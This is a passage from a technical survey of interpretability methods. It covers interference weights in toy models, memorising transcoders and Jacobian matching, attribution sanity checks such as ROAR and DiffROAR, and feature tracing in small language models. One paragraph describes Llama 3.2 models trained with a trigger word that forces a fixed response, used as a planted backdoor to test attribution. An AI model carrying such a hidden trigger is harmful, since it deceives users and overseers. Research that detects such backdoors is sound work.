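The toy network is trained to reproduce its input. Olah and colleagues treat it as the simplest possible circuit, which copies each feature to itself. The matrix U = WᵀW holds the virtual weights, and ideally it would be the identity matrix, with a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features. Their first version had 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. U therefore has rank at most 20 and can't equal the 100 × 100 identity matrix, so many of the 9,900 weights between different features can't be zero.

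They use two definitions of an interference weight, which *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later stated explicitly. The first is the observed weight minus the ideal weight. The second applies the loss test to one weight at a time and counts a weight as real only if deleting it raises the loss. The definitions can give different results. A weight of 0.8 whose ideal value is 1 contains −0.2 of interference under the first definition, but it is a real weight under the second because deleting it raises the loss.

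The loss test works here because the features are independent. Suppose the weight from feature j to feature i is 0.2 and only j is active, with an activation of 1. If the bias is zero, output i is 0.2 when it should be 0, and deleting the weight removes the error. If the weight is −0.2, the ReLU sets output i to 0, so the weight causes an error only when feature i is also active, making its output 0.2 too low. Neither weight reduces the loss on average. With correlated features, like "December" and "Christmas", the same test would classify some overlaps as real.

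Olah and colleagues conclude that toy models can reproduce interference weights. The distribution of weights resembled one that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) had found between the features of a one-layer language model and its output tokens. This suggested that real models have interference weights too, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has since demonstrated one directly. Olah and colleagues also conclude that researchers will often want to filter these weights out. They think this is probably acceptable when checking a model's alignment, but say that claim needs serious scrutiny, partly because interference weights may be one cause of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model fail).

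Attribution on a single example already filters out some of the unrelated weights, because it leaves out inactive inputs. If the 100 directions were random, the absolute values of the 99 unrelated weights into one output would sum to about 18, compared with 1 for the real weight. But only about two of those 99 inputs are active at a time, and their combined score would be about 0.35. Olah and colleagues designed attribution graphs largely for this reason.

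In this first model, real weights are mostly larger than interference weights, so a simple cut-off by size would separate them fairly well. The feature for base64 text (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) in *Towards Monosemanticity* doesn't allow this, because its real and interference weights overlap in size. To reproduce the overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced the copying task with a more complex target:

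y = ReLU(Ax + v)

Here A is a sparse random matrix and v is −0.1 for every output. The network again has a bottleneck, this time from 128 features to 16 dimensions. A consists of eight blocks in which about 10% of the entries are non-zero. This makes roughly 200 true connections among more than 16,000 virtual weights, or fewer than two true inputs per output on average. Each input is active 30% of the time, so on a typical example an output receives contributions from about 38 active inputs, nearly all of them unrelated to it in A.

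In this model, real and interference weights overlapped in size only in networks that were not fully trained. Olah and colleagues found no settings that let them train to convergence and keep all the properties they wanted. It is unclear how closely the model resembles a fully trained language model.

Their second conclusion is about how to find interference weights in practice. The loss test needs one ablation for every pair of features, and a dictionary of ten million features has 100 trillion pairs. So they compared the loss test with four measures that need less computation: the size of the weight, its average attribution, its average attribution weighted towards cases where the target is strongly active, and how often it has any effect. They counted a weight as real if deleting it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The four measures looked much more promising when judged by how much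 of the total loss effect they captured than by how many real weights they found, since missing an unimportant weight does little damage. In large models, they suggest running the loss test on a small sample of weights to check the other measures.

The total loss effect in that comparison sums the effects of deleting weights one at a time, and deleting many together could have a different effect. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out that a complete causal account of n components would require intervening on every subset, or 2ⁿ runs of the model. Their method instead learns a ranking of the components. At each training step, it picks a random number k, keeps approximately the k highest-scoring components intact, replaces the rest with their values on another input, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's behaviour. Olah and colleagues had similarly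 suggested learning which virtual weights to switch off, under a small penalty for keeping them.

Olah and colleagues' third conclusion is that there is still much more to learn about interference weights from toy models. One open problem is that features may share weights in a way that isn't simply additive. Suppose two features are never active together, and a network has to double both through a single dimension. It can use the same doubling for both by storing them as h = x₁ − x₂ and computing y₁ = ReLU(2h) and y₂ = ReLU(−2h). The virtual weight from x₂ to y₁ is −2, as large in magnitude as the true weight from x₁, but it never causes an error. In another variant, Olah and colleagues used two groups of 100 features and allowed only one group to be active at a time. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. The size of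 a virtual weight can therefore be a poor guide to whether it ever matters.

### A transcoder that memorises

In Olah's absolute-value example, the original network has no interference, and the fault lies in the transcoder. Olah distinguishes SAEs, which model a representation, from transcoders, which model a computation. Any understandable set of features that reproduces a representation is a legitimate description of it, but a transcoder must produce the right output by the right method. A transcoder replaces only one layer and must match that layer's output, which limits the wrong methods it can use, but the example shows that it can still use one.

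Two ReLU neurons per input compute the absolute value exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The first neuron is on when xᵢ is positive and the second when it is negative. Output i depends on input i alone, so the Jacobian is diagonal, with 1 for each positive input and −1 for each negative one. At zero the derivative is undefined, and software usually sets it to 0. In sparse training data, each input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learned almost exactly these neurons.

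Olah then added the repeated vector, p, to the training data:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

With p making up 5% of the examples, the transcoder learned an extra feature that adds

p · ReLU(λp·x − b)

to the output. The dot product p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, λ is a learned scale and b a learned threshold. If λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature has an activation of 1 at p and is off whenever the first three inputs sum to 2 or less. It recognises p and writes p to the output. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. Nothing in the original function treats p as special.

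A transcoder can learn such a feature from a network that doesn't memorise, but only if the data point is repeated and training penalises active features. When Olah varied the number of repeats and the strength of the penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product.

A rough calculation shows why. Olah used a tanh penalty, which comes closer to counting active features than the usual penalty on the sum of activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives one version, in which the penalty for each feature is tanh(4 × activation × decoder length). At p, the exact solution has three active features, so its penalty is almost 3, while the penalty for the memorising feature is almost 1. Memorising therefore reduces the average penalty per training example by about 2 × the share of examples that equal p × the strength of the penalty.

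Olah measured memorisation by testing whether a feature's contribution at p points more strongly along p as a whole than along any one of p's three components. A feature that writes p scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73, while one that writes only the first component scores zero. He calls this measure crude. He also compared each transcoder feature's outputs over many data points with those of a set of ideal circuits, including the ordinary ReLUs and the memorising feature, and recorded what the ideal circuits couldn't explain.

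### The Jacobian of the memorising feature

When the memorising feature is on, its activation changes at the rate λpᵀ as x changes. The feature writes that activation along p, so its Jacobian is

λppᵀ

The entry in row i and column j is λpᵢpⱼ, which is λ when pᵢ and pⱼ are both 1 and zero otherwise. If p has three ones, the nonzero entries form a 3 × 3 block. The true Jacobian has ones on the diagonal of that block and zeros elsewhere in it.

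Each active input equals 1, so gradient times input also gives λ for every pair in the block. The table compares the two networks for the first output, with λ = 1 and b = 2. For the transcoder, it covers only the memorising feature.

| Contribution to y₁ at p | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution in the original | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution in the transcoder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in the original when the input is removed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
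| Fall in the transcoder when the input is removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If p contains n ones, the transcoder's derivative attributes each of the n outputs equally to one related input and n − 1 unrelated ones. The dictionary alone causes this mixing, since the original network has no superposition and the derivative describes the transcoder correctly. Ablation inside the transcoder would also confirm the attributions.

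A memorising feature in a transcoder isn't always a fault. Olah notes that language models very likely memorise some of their training data, so a faithful transcoder should have features that memorise it too.

The transcoder also makes errors at inputs other than p. Its ordinary features for the first three inputs had to stay off at p, where the memorising feature takes over, so training tilted their directions away from p. For example, suppose the feature for the first input became ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), which is off at p. When the first three inputs are 1, 0.5 and 0, it outputs 0.7 and attributes −0.3 to x₂, whereas the original outputs 1 and ignores x₂. A researcher who finds small, incorrect attributions on ordinary text could be seeing a side effect of the memorisation of a different passage.

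The number of active features limits how closely any transcoder's Jacobian can match the original's at a given point. Each active feature adds one matrix, (decoder direction) × (encoder direction)ᵀ, to the transcoder's Jacobian, and the rank of the sum, which is the number of independent directions it responds to, can't exceed the number of terms. At p, the original responds to n independent directions and the memorising feature to only one. The cosine similarity between their Jacobians, flattened into vectors, is 1/√n, or 0.58 when p has three ones. Agreement is also low in large transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured about 0.3 in one case, and Lindsey, Chen and colleagues report in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that agreement appears to get worse with scale.

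### Jacobian matching

As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. A ReLU layer's Jacobian is a sum over its active neurons. Reordering the neurons doesn't change this sum, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. Both changes alter the raw weights, even though the mechanism stays the same. Because the sum includes only active neurons, the Jacobians at many data points also record which neurons are active together.

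Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between all the entries of the two matrices. Computing both matrices at every training step would be extremely expensive. Olah instead multiplies each Jacobian by a random vector v and compares the results, using

K‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

where K is a constant that depends on the length of v. The average over random vectors equals the full penalty, and backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in training, makes each estimate cheap.

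The memorising feature with λ = 1 provides a check. The difference between its 3 × 3 block and the true one has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so the full penalty is 6. Suppose each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, for which K = 1. If the first three signs agree, which has probability ¼, multiplying the difference by v gives a vector whose entries are all 2 or all −2, with squared length 12. Otherwise, two entries of the product are zero and its squared length is 4. The average is ¼ × 12 + ¾ × 4 = 6. A single estimate can be off by a factor of two, but the errors average out over many training steps.

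In the experiment with the repeated data point, Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature. The ordinary features for the first three inputs remained slightly tilted, so the transcoder still didn't match the exact solution.

A transcoder trained with the penalty could also correct its Jacobian on the training data while still producing its output by memorisation. It could do this by adding features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 0.999) has an activation of only 0.001 at x₁ = 1, but it contributes a slope of 1 to the Jacobian. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call this kind of manipulation gradient masking. Barely active units like these also inflate gradient-times-input scores.

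For the feature in this example, a penalty on the sum of activations is 0.001. Olah reports that the tanh penalty helps significantly, but it doesn't solve the problem completely. With the formula above and a decoder of length 1, the penalty would be 0.004, whereas a true count of active features would give 1. He suggests another term that penalises each active feature by the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights. This product is the size of the feature's contribution to the Jacobian, so a steep but barely active feature would receive the full penalty.

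### Why superposition blurs the Jacobian

A perfect match may not be desirable in a real language model, because Olah expects superposition to add small responses to the Jacobian that a transcoder shouldn't reproduce. In his example, a feature is spread over ten neurons, and the Jacobian has one large response and nine small ones. These are its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix responds along a set of perpendicular input directions.

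In one constructed network, each feature occupies ten ReLU neurons, with input and output weights of 1/√10 on each, so its total strength through the layer is 10 × 1/10 = 1. Each of the ten neurons for French text also belongs to one other feature, a different one for each neuron. All the features have perpendicular directions outside the layer. When only the French feature is active, only its ten neurons are on, and the Jacobian has one singular value of 1.1 and nine of 0.1.

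The small values come from fragments of other features. Each of the ten features that share a neuron with French has one of its own ten neurons on, so the layer would pass on a tenth of any small increase in that feature. The French output would also respond to the increase, with a slope of 0.1. Gradient times input gives these features a score of zero while they are inactive. If all ten had an activation of 1, the French output would have an attribution of 1 to French and 0.1 to each of the ten, so together they would contribute as much as French. The original layer's own Jacobian therefore gives mixed attributions, even without a transcoder.

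A transcoder that uses a single feature for French can reproduce only the large singular value, which in this example is enough for a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the true Jacobian. If each neuron instead belonged to five other features, there would be one singular value of 1.5 and nine of 0.5, and the best possible similarity would fall to 0.71. Jacobian matching therefore penalises transcoders that leave out interference as well as unfaithful ones, and a low similarity between a transcoder and a language model's layer could come from either problem.

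Olah offers the blurring argument as an intuition, without an experiment. He asks readers to treat the whole note like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, with "significant caveats and low confidence throughout". The earlier note on interference weights has the same warning. Olah claims only that Jacobian matching works in this example, not that it is the ideal solution.

### Known units in more realistic networks

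Larger experiments with known units suggest that imperfect dictionaries are not limited to absolute values. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each token, so its output is exactly the sum of eight known vectors. Most of the neurons they examined respond to something recognisable, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

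They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving both the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. For each true output vector, they found the closest vector in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. In this model's 256 dimensions, the closest of 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24. A vector with a similarity of 0.709 has about half its squared length along the true vector, and one with 0.465 has about a fifth. An attribution through such a feature mixes in whatever lies in the other directions the feature covers.

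Shabalin and Piotrowski used a layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B as the known mechanism. They trained MLP layers of equal or smaller width to reproduce its output, then checked how many of the original layer's 10,240 neurons reappeared. A copy of the same width contained close matches for 72.6% of them, but a copy a quarter as wide contained matches for only 6.3%. Reconstruction declined much less, and even a copy an eighth as wide missed only about 15% of the variance in the layer's output.

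One of the missing neurons responds to opening brackets in parenthetical asides. When it is strongly active, the neurons in a copy that push the copy's output furthest in its direction respond to em dashes, to commas and line breaks, and to digits. Attribution in the copy would correctly trace the output to those neurons, although the original layer uses a single neuron for brackets. The copy also has a neuron for brackets before citations, but it pushes the output the wrong way. The em-dash neuron is not an arbitrary substitute, because on 87 of the 100 tokens that activate it most, the original bracket neuron is also among its layer's 32 most active.

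## Attribution tests with known relevant inputs

Researchers can also check attributions on images, text and molecules if they control which inputs the network uses. They can plant a signal in the training data, so that only one part of each example predicts the answer, or set the network's weights by hand. The tests below mostly score pixels, words or atoms instead of SAE features, but they use the same derivatives.

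### Sanity checks with randomised networks

Researchers had often judged attributions for image classifiers by how they looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks that don't depend on appearance. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The second trains another copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them. If the attributions in either check stay the same as the original network's, they can't explain what that network learned.

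The plain gradient changed substantially in both checks. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, barely changed when the weights were randomised. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores lost their correlation with the originals almost immediately. The outline came from the input, which both methods multiply by a derivative.

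Feature attribution has the same weakness. Inactive features always score zero, so even a network with random weights would produce a list of features that are active on the text, and some of them would probably look relevant to a reader. So one sensible-looking input feature in a mixed attribution is weak evidence that the attribution is right.

A method can pass both checks and still be wrong, since they only test whether the attributions depend on the weights and labels. Whether a method passes also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate network to recognise each one. Guided Backprop passed this version of the check, so its earlier failure doesn't show that its attributions are independent of the network on every task.

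### Remove and retrain

A more direct test removes the inputs with the highest scores and measures how much accuracy falls. But a network may fail on the altered images simply because they are unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the original photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. A new classifier trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

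ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks as most important, then trains new networks on the altered images. A check on artificial data used 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and a deliberately wrong ranking that put the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all twelve uninformative inputs were gone. On three large image datasets, the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking. Two other methods did much better, one averaging the squares of many noisy gradients and the other taking their variance.

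ROAR measures how much information the removed pixels held for a new network, which may differ from what the original network used. If neighbouring pixels carry the same information, removing the important pixels may not lower accuracy at all. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution is. The drop to 0.5% is a reason for caution in experiments on language models too, because ablating many features at once can damage the output simply by creating unusual activations.

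### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, extended ROAR to compare the highest-ranked pixels with the lowest-ranked ones. They ranked pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit, without multiplying by the pixel's value. They then trained one set of new networks on images that kept only the top k% of pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. Their measure is

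DiffROAR(k) = test accuracy with the top k% − test accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

They applied the measure to standard networks and to networks made robust by adversarial training. This method repeatedly finds the small change to each training image that most increases the loss, and trains the network to classify the changed image correctly.

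| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | MLP | Positive | Positive and higher |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | MLP | No better than random at most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten groups) | ResNet18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

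Training against larger changes raised the scores further. Robust models also outscored standard ones in three other image architectures. With 20% of pixels kept, the standard versions scored about −5%, 2% and 1%, while the robust versions all scored about 15%.

Like ROAR, DiffROAR assumes that the new networks rely on the same information as the original. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which pixels were relevant.

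### BlockMNIST and leakage

Each BlockMNIST image has two square blocks, one above the other, in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains a pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the whole null block to zero almost never changed a prediction.

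The gradients of the standard networks still highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient on one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained standard networks on images where the digit was always at the top, and the gradients then highlighted only the digit.

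Shah and colleagues report in an appendix that integrated gradients leaked in the same way. Occlusion, which covers small patches of the image and uses no derivatives, also leaked. Changes to the null block therefore affected the networks' outputs, even though removing it rarely changed the predicted class. A derivative can be correct here, because drawing part of a digit in the null block could change the output. But it could mislead a reader who wants to know what determined the class of the actual image into concluding that the lines in that block mattered.

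### A proof for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task. Each input has d blocks, and the signal appears in one of the first d/2, chosen at random. The signal is a fixed vector multiplied by the class label, +1 or −1. Every block also contains a little noise, so the last d/2 blocks contain only noise.

The theorem concerns infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Under known conditions, training such a network leads to a maximum-margin classifier, which makes its least confident correct answer as confident as possible for a given weight size. If the noise is smaller than 1/(10d), there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient has the same non-zero size on all of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the rest. The gradient therefore shows which blocks can contain a signal, but not which block contains it in a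 particular input.

The proof constructs this classifier from two kinds of neuron, and both respond to the sum of the first d/2 blocks. With ten blocks of one number each and no noise, the classifier can be simplified to

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

One of the five inputs is +1 or −1 and the others are 0, so the sign of the sum is always the correct class. The derivative is correctly 1 for every input, because the network adds them all.

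In this noiseless case, gradient times input gives the correct attribution because the four inputs without the signal are zero. It would still assign attribution to an irrelevant input if that input were active, like the lines in the null block.

### Why adversarial training makes gradients readable

The simplified task suggests that adversarial training produces a different mechanism. Suppose an adversary can change each input by up to 0.3. If the signal is +1, the adversary can lower it to 0.7 and set the other four inputs to −0.3. The sum is then −0.5, so the summing network gives the wrong answer. A network that checks each input against a threshold resists this attack:

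g(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)]

The signal of 0.7 contributes 1.1, and the inputs at −0.3 contribute nothing because they are below the threshold. On the original input, the slope is 3 for the signal and 0 for everything else. The gradient is readable because the network now treats each position separately.

Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to neurons of this form. They couldn't prove it, but their experiments support it. In adversarially trained networks, neurons that respond mainly to one input had large outgoing weights, and most biases were negative, which creates thresholds. Standard training could be expected to find the summing solution instead, because the formulas in the appendix give it more than six times the margin of the thresholded one for weights of the same size.

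On the real image benchmarks, the robust networks were also less accurate than the standard ones on unaltered images, so the two kinds of network compute different functions. A clean gradient from a robust network therefore can't be used to interpret a standard network's gradient.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, offer an account of what makes a gradient readable. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, called the image manifold. At any image, the tangent space contains the small changes that keep the image realistic. They propose that people find an attribution more readable the more of it lies in this space. For an attribution E, they measure

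fraction in tangent space = length of E's projection onto the tangent space / length of E

The digit images came from a network that takes only ten numbers as input, so that the tangent space would be known exactly. Each image had 1,024 pixels, so a random attribution would have about √(10/1024), or 0.1, of its length in the tangent space. The average fraction was 0.31 for a standard network's gradient, 0.40 for gradient times input and 0.68 for a robust network's gradient. Measured by squared length, about 10% of the standard gradient lay in the tangent space, compared with 46% of the robust one. In a user study, participants judged the part of an attribution inside the tangent space more readable than the part outside it in all 580 responses.

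A standard network's gradient therefore contains a readable part, which projection can extract without retraining. But projection would also make random noise more readable, because every direction in the tangent space is a realistic change to the image. The unreadable part of a gradient may also correctly describe how the network responds to unrealistic changes. The evidence favours the view that adversarial training changes the mechanism, although Shah and colleagues leave open how it reduces leakage in larger networks.

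### Hand-built networks with one behaviour each

A trained network may not use the signal that researchers planted. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with images of shapes on textured backgrounds that didn't predict the class. About 95% of gradient-times-input attribution fell on the shape in a convolutional network, but only 71% in a vision transformer. The transformer's attribution outside the shape could be an error, or the transformer could have used the background.

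To avoid this ambiguity, Lee and colleagues built small networks by hand, each with one behaviour that might cause problems for attribution. They compared these with ordinary networks trained on the same data. The table shows three of the tests, and lower numbers are better. Shapley sampling, like SHAP, averages an input's effect over different orders of adding the inputs.

| Test | Network | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling |
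|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting features (error) | Hand-built | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| Conflicting features (error) | Trained | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.068 |
| Meaningful zeros (error) | Hand-built | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Meaningful zeros (error) | Trained | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Shattered gradients (instability) | Hand-built | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Shattered gradients (instability) | Trained | 96.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |

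In the conflict test, one input cancels the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature may suggest that a patient is at low risk, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In the hand-built network, the conflict switches a hidden neuron off, so both inputs score zero. Lee and colleagues speculate that trained networks do better because they spread the conflict over several neurons.

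The second test uses inputs that matter when their value is zero, such as a heart rate of zero. Gradient times input always gives these inputs zero attribution. It would do the same for an SAE feature whose absence affects a later feature.

The shattered-gradient test measures how much the attribution scores change when the input changes slightly. The trained network predicted the outputs almost perfectly, but its gradient-times-input scores were about 50 times less stable than those of the hand-built network. But unstable scores aren't necessarily wrong, because a correct explanation of an unstable network would also be unstable.

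The conflict and zero tests define the correct score by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, and measuring the effect. This favours methods that work similarly, including Shapley sampling. Lee and colleagues also judged the trained networks against the intended behaviour, so the networks' errors partly reflect imperfect learning.

One test used two versions of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, both trained to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. In the version that did this more reliably, ablation assigned all of the attribution to the trigger word, Shapley sampling assigned 67%, and integrated gradients assigned only 4%. Integrated gradients may have done poorly because it uses gradients at points between two tokens' vectors, which don't correspond to any token. In the less reliable version, even ablation assigned only 8% to the trigger word.

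### Identical motifs and irrelevant atoms

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, built 14 larger networks by hand, each of which detects a particular arrangement of atoms, called a motif, in a molecule. The networks pass messages between bonded atoms over several layers and then combine the results for all atoms into one output. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules from the PubChem database, so an attribution method should never rank an atom outside the motif above one inside it.

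In one version, the output is the largest value at any atom. If a molecule contains two copies of the motif, the gradient goes to only one of them. The other scores zero, although it would produce the detection by itself. A second version replaces the maximum with a smooth "or" that levels off at 1. Gradient times input then fails because the output is saturated, while integrated gradients ranks the atoms perfectly for most motifs.

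Integrated gradients still leaks onto irrelevant atoms for some motifs. In about 15% of cases for one motif, at least one atom outside it outranks an atom inside it. Matuszek and colleagues traced an example to a neuron that detects a nitrogen atom bonded to four carbons. Each carbon's message is the product of three inputs, for the carbon, the nitrogen and the bond. When integrated gradients scales all inputs by α, each message becomes α³, and the neuron computes

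ReLU(4α³ − 3)

The neuron switches on when α reaches about 0.91. Above that value, a small increase in any of the four carbons, including the one outside the motif, raises the neuron's activation. Close to α = 1, this rise in activation reaches the output, so the irrelevant carbon receives a positive score.

Removing that carbon completely doesn't change the output, because the network has a separate circuit for nitrogen atoms with three carbons. But a partly present carbon can switch off the three-carbon circuit without fully activating the four-carbon one, and the output falls to zero. Integrated gradients therefore measures a real dependence that exists only for impossible inputs, since no real molecule contains part of an atom.

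The amount of leakage depends on how the network implements its rule. Matuszek and colleagues built two detectors for another motif that make the same predictions on real molecules. Integrated gradients ranks the atoms perfectly in the first detector. The second also passes redundant messages between neighbouring atoms, and the attribution spreads across the molecule. They caution that they have shown such failures are possible but have not shown how common they are in trained networks.

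### Planted signals and learned features

Planted signals, such as a digit, a trigger word or a motif, are simpler than the features a language model learns. They are easy to recognise, and researchers know in advance that they determine the answer. Learned features have no independent definition, and several may contribute to the same output. The hand-built molecular networks also give each intermediate step its own position in an atom's vector, so their features don't overlap as they would in superposition. A method that passes these tests could still give mixed attributions in a language model because of interference or a poor dictionary.

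## Case studies of single features

To study features that a language model learned by itself, researchers examine one output feature at a time. They look at what its input features respond to and then change those inputs, because they have no planted signal to compare the attributions with.

### Checking a suspicious attribution

The check starts with a text on which the output feature is strongly active. The researcher calculates an attribution for every active input feature and sorts the results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the largest scores as a shortlist of possible connections that still need testing by ablation.

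Any cut-off for the shortlist lets some features in by chance. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps earlier features whose virtual weights lie at least three standard deviations from the average. If 16,384 weights followed a bell curve, about 22 would be that far above the average even if none served a purpose.

The researcher then reads texts on which the features are active. Farnik and colleagues shaded each token of a short text by the input feature's activation, the output feature's activation and the Jacobian entry that connects them. The shading shows whether the two features interact on the same kind of text, which separate lists of top examples can't show. Top examples also cover only a feature's strongest activations, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues sampled 100 texts from its full activation range.

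Comparing decoder directions shows how much of a score could come from overlap. Suppose a related feature j and an unrelated feature k have decoder directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of c. Then dₖ = c dⱼ + r, where r is perpendicular to dⱼ, and

eᵢ · J dₖ = c (eᵢ · J dⱼ) + eᵢ · J r

If c is 0.3 and the related feature has a weight of 1, overlap alone gives the unrelated feature a weight of 0.3. That would explain most of an observed weight of 0.35, but only a third of a weight of 0.9. Overlap can be useful, as with "December" and "Christmas", so a connection that overlap explains isn't necessarily interference.

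The last step is ablation, which *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) describes for SAEs on neighbouring layers. The researcher encodes the residual stream with the first SAE, sets one feature to zero and decodes the result. They then add back what the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that the ablated feature is the only change, and run the next layer to see which of its features respond. According to the paper, this misses redundant causes, such as two "sibling" features that can each activate the output feature.

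Ablation can also exaggerate a connection. Many SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps the k features with the highest preactivations and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and the three highest preactivations are 1.00, 0.52 and 0.50. An ablation that raises the third by 0.03 increases that feature's activation from 0 to 0.53 and reduces the second feature's activation from 0.52 to 0.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single features in five public pairs of TopK SAEs. This changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. An attribution graph holds the selection fixed, and in one pair its median error was 0.739 of the size of the true change. Selecting the top k again with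 the same derivatives reduced the error to 0.121, so most of the error came from the selection rule and not from the layer's curvature.

In a test on subject–verb agreement, however, selecting the active features again made predictions of the model's output less accurate. Li found that the features entering and leaving the selection, when decoded back into the residual stream, produced a larger change than the model did, so some of the jumps in feature activation are artefacts of the dictionary. Comparing an attribution with the change in the output feature's preactivation is safer, because the preactivation doesn't jump.

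### How to trace a feature through an MLP layer

In a two-week project in the winter of 2023–24, four researchers applied most of these steps to five SAE features. They used two small language models, GELU-1L and GELU-2L, which have one and two layers respectively and a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens. GELU is a smooth nonlinearity similar to ReLU. Each SAE had 16,384 features. The researchers called the work preliminary and said they chose the features in a fairly unprincipled way, but they dropped none after starting.

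They began by differentiating the output feature's preactivation with respect to the MLP layer's input, on a text where the feature was active. This gives a direction in the residual stream:

n = Jᵀeᵢ

The dot product of n with any vector added to the residual stream estimates how much that vector contributes to the feature. In the one-layer model, the SAE takes the neurons' activations as input, so J covers only the part of the layer up to the neurons.

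The researchers then projected n onto the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. This "de-embedding" scores every token in the vocabulary, including those that aren't in the text. A high score predicts that the feature would respond to that token.

The same approach works for attention. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, applies a fixed matrix to the vector of the token it attends to. Multiplying n by the transpose of that matrix and de-embedding the result shows which tokens would activate the feature if the head attended to them. The score for a feature of an earlier layer is n · dⱼ, which equals eᵢ · J dⱼ, the bracketed term in the feature-to-feature formula.

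### Five features in GELU-1L and GELU-2L

One GELU-1L feature seemed to respond only to the token (', an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, in Python code. De-embedding ranked (' highest, as expected, but the other top tokens included the Hindi character ह. When the researchers ran the model on a prompt containing ह, the feature fired, though less strongly than on ('. The feature's top activating examples had not shown this response.

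Similar embeddings alone don't explain why the feature activates on both (' and the Hindi character ह. Other tokens were more similar to (' than ह was, but they didn't activate the feature. It remains unclear whether the feature is meant to detect both tokens or whether ह is an unwanted side effect.

Another feature responds to "is" after "it", as in "It is recommended". De-embedding through one attention head gave variants of "it". Through a second head, all the top twenty tokens seemed unrelated, including the word fragments "stitial" and "undes". Both fragments raised the feature's activation when the researchers put them before "it is", but a comma had a larger effect than either. A full stop also raised the activation, although it ranked only 9,097th for that head.

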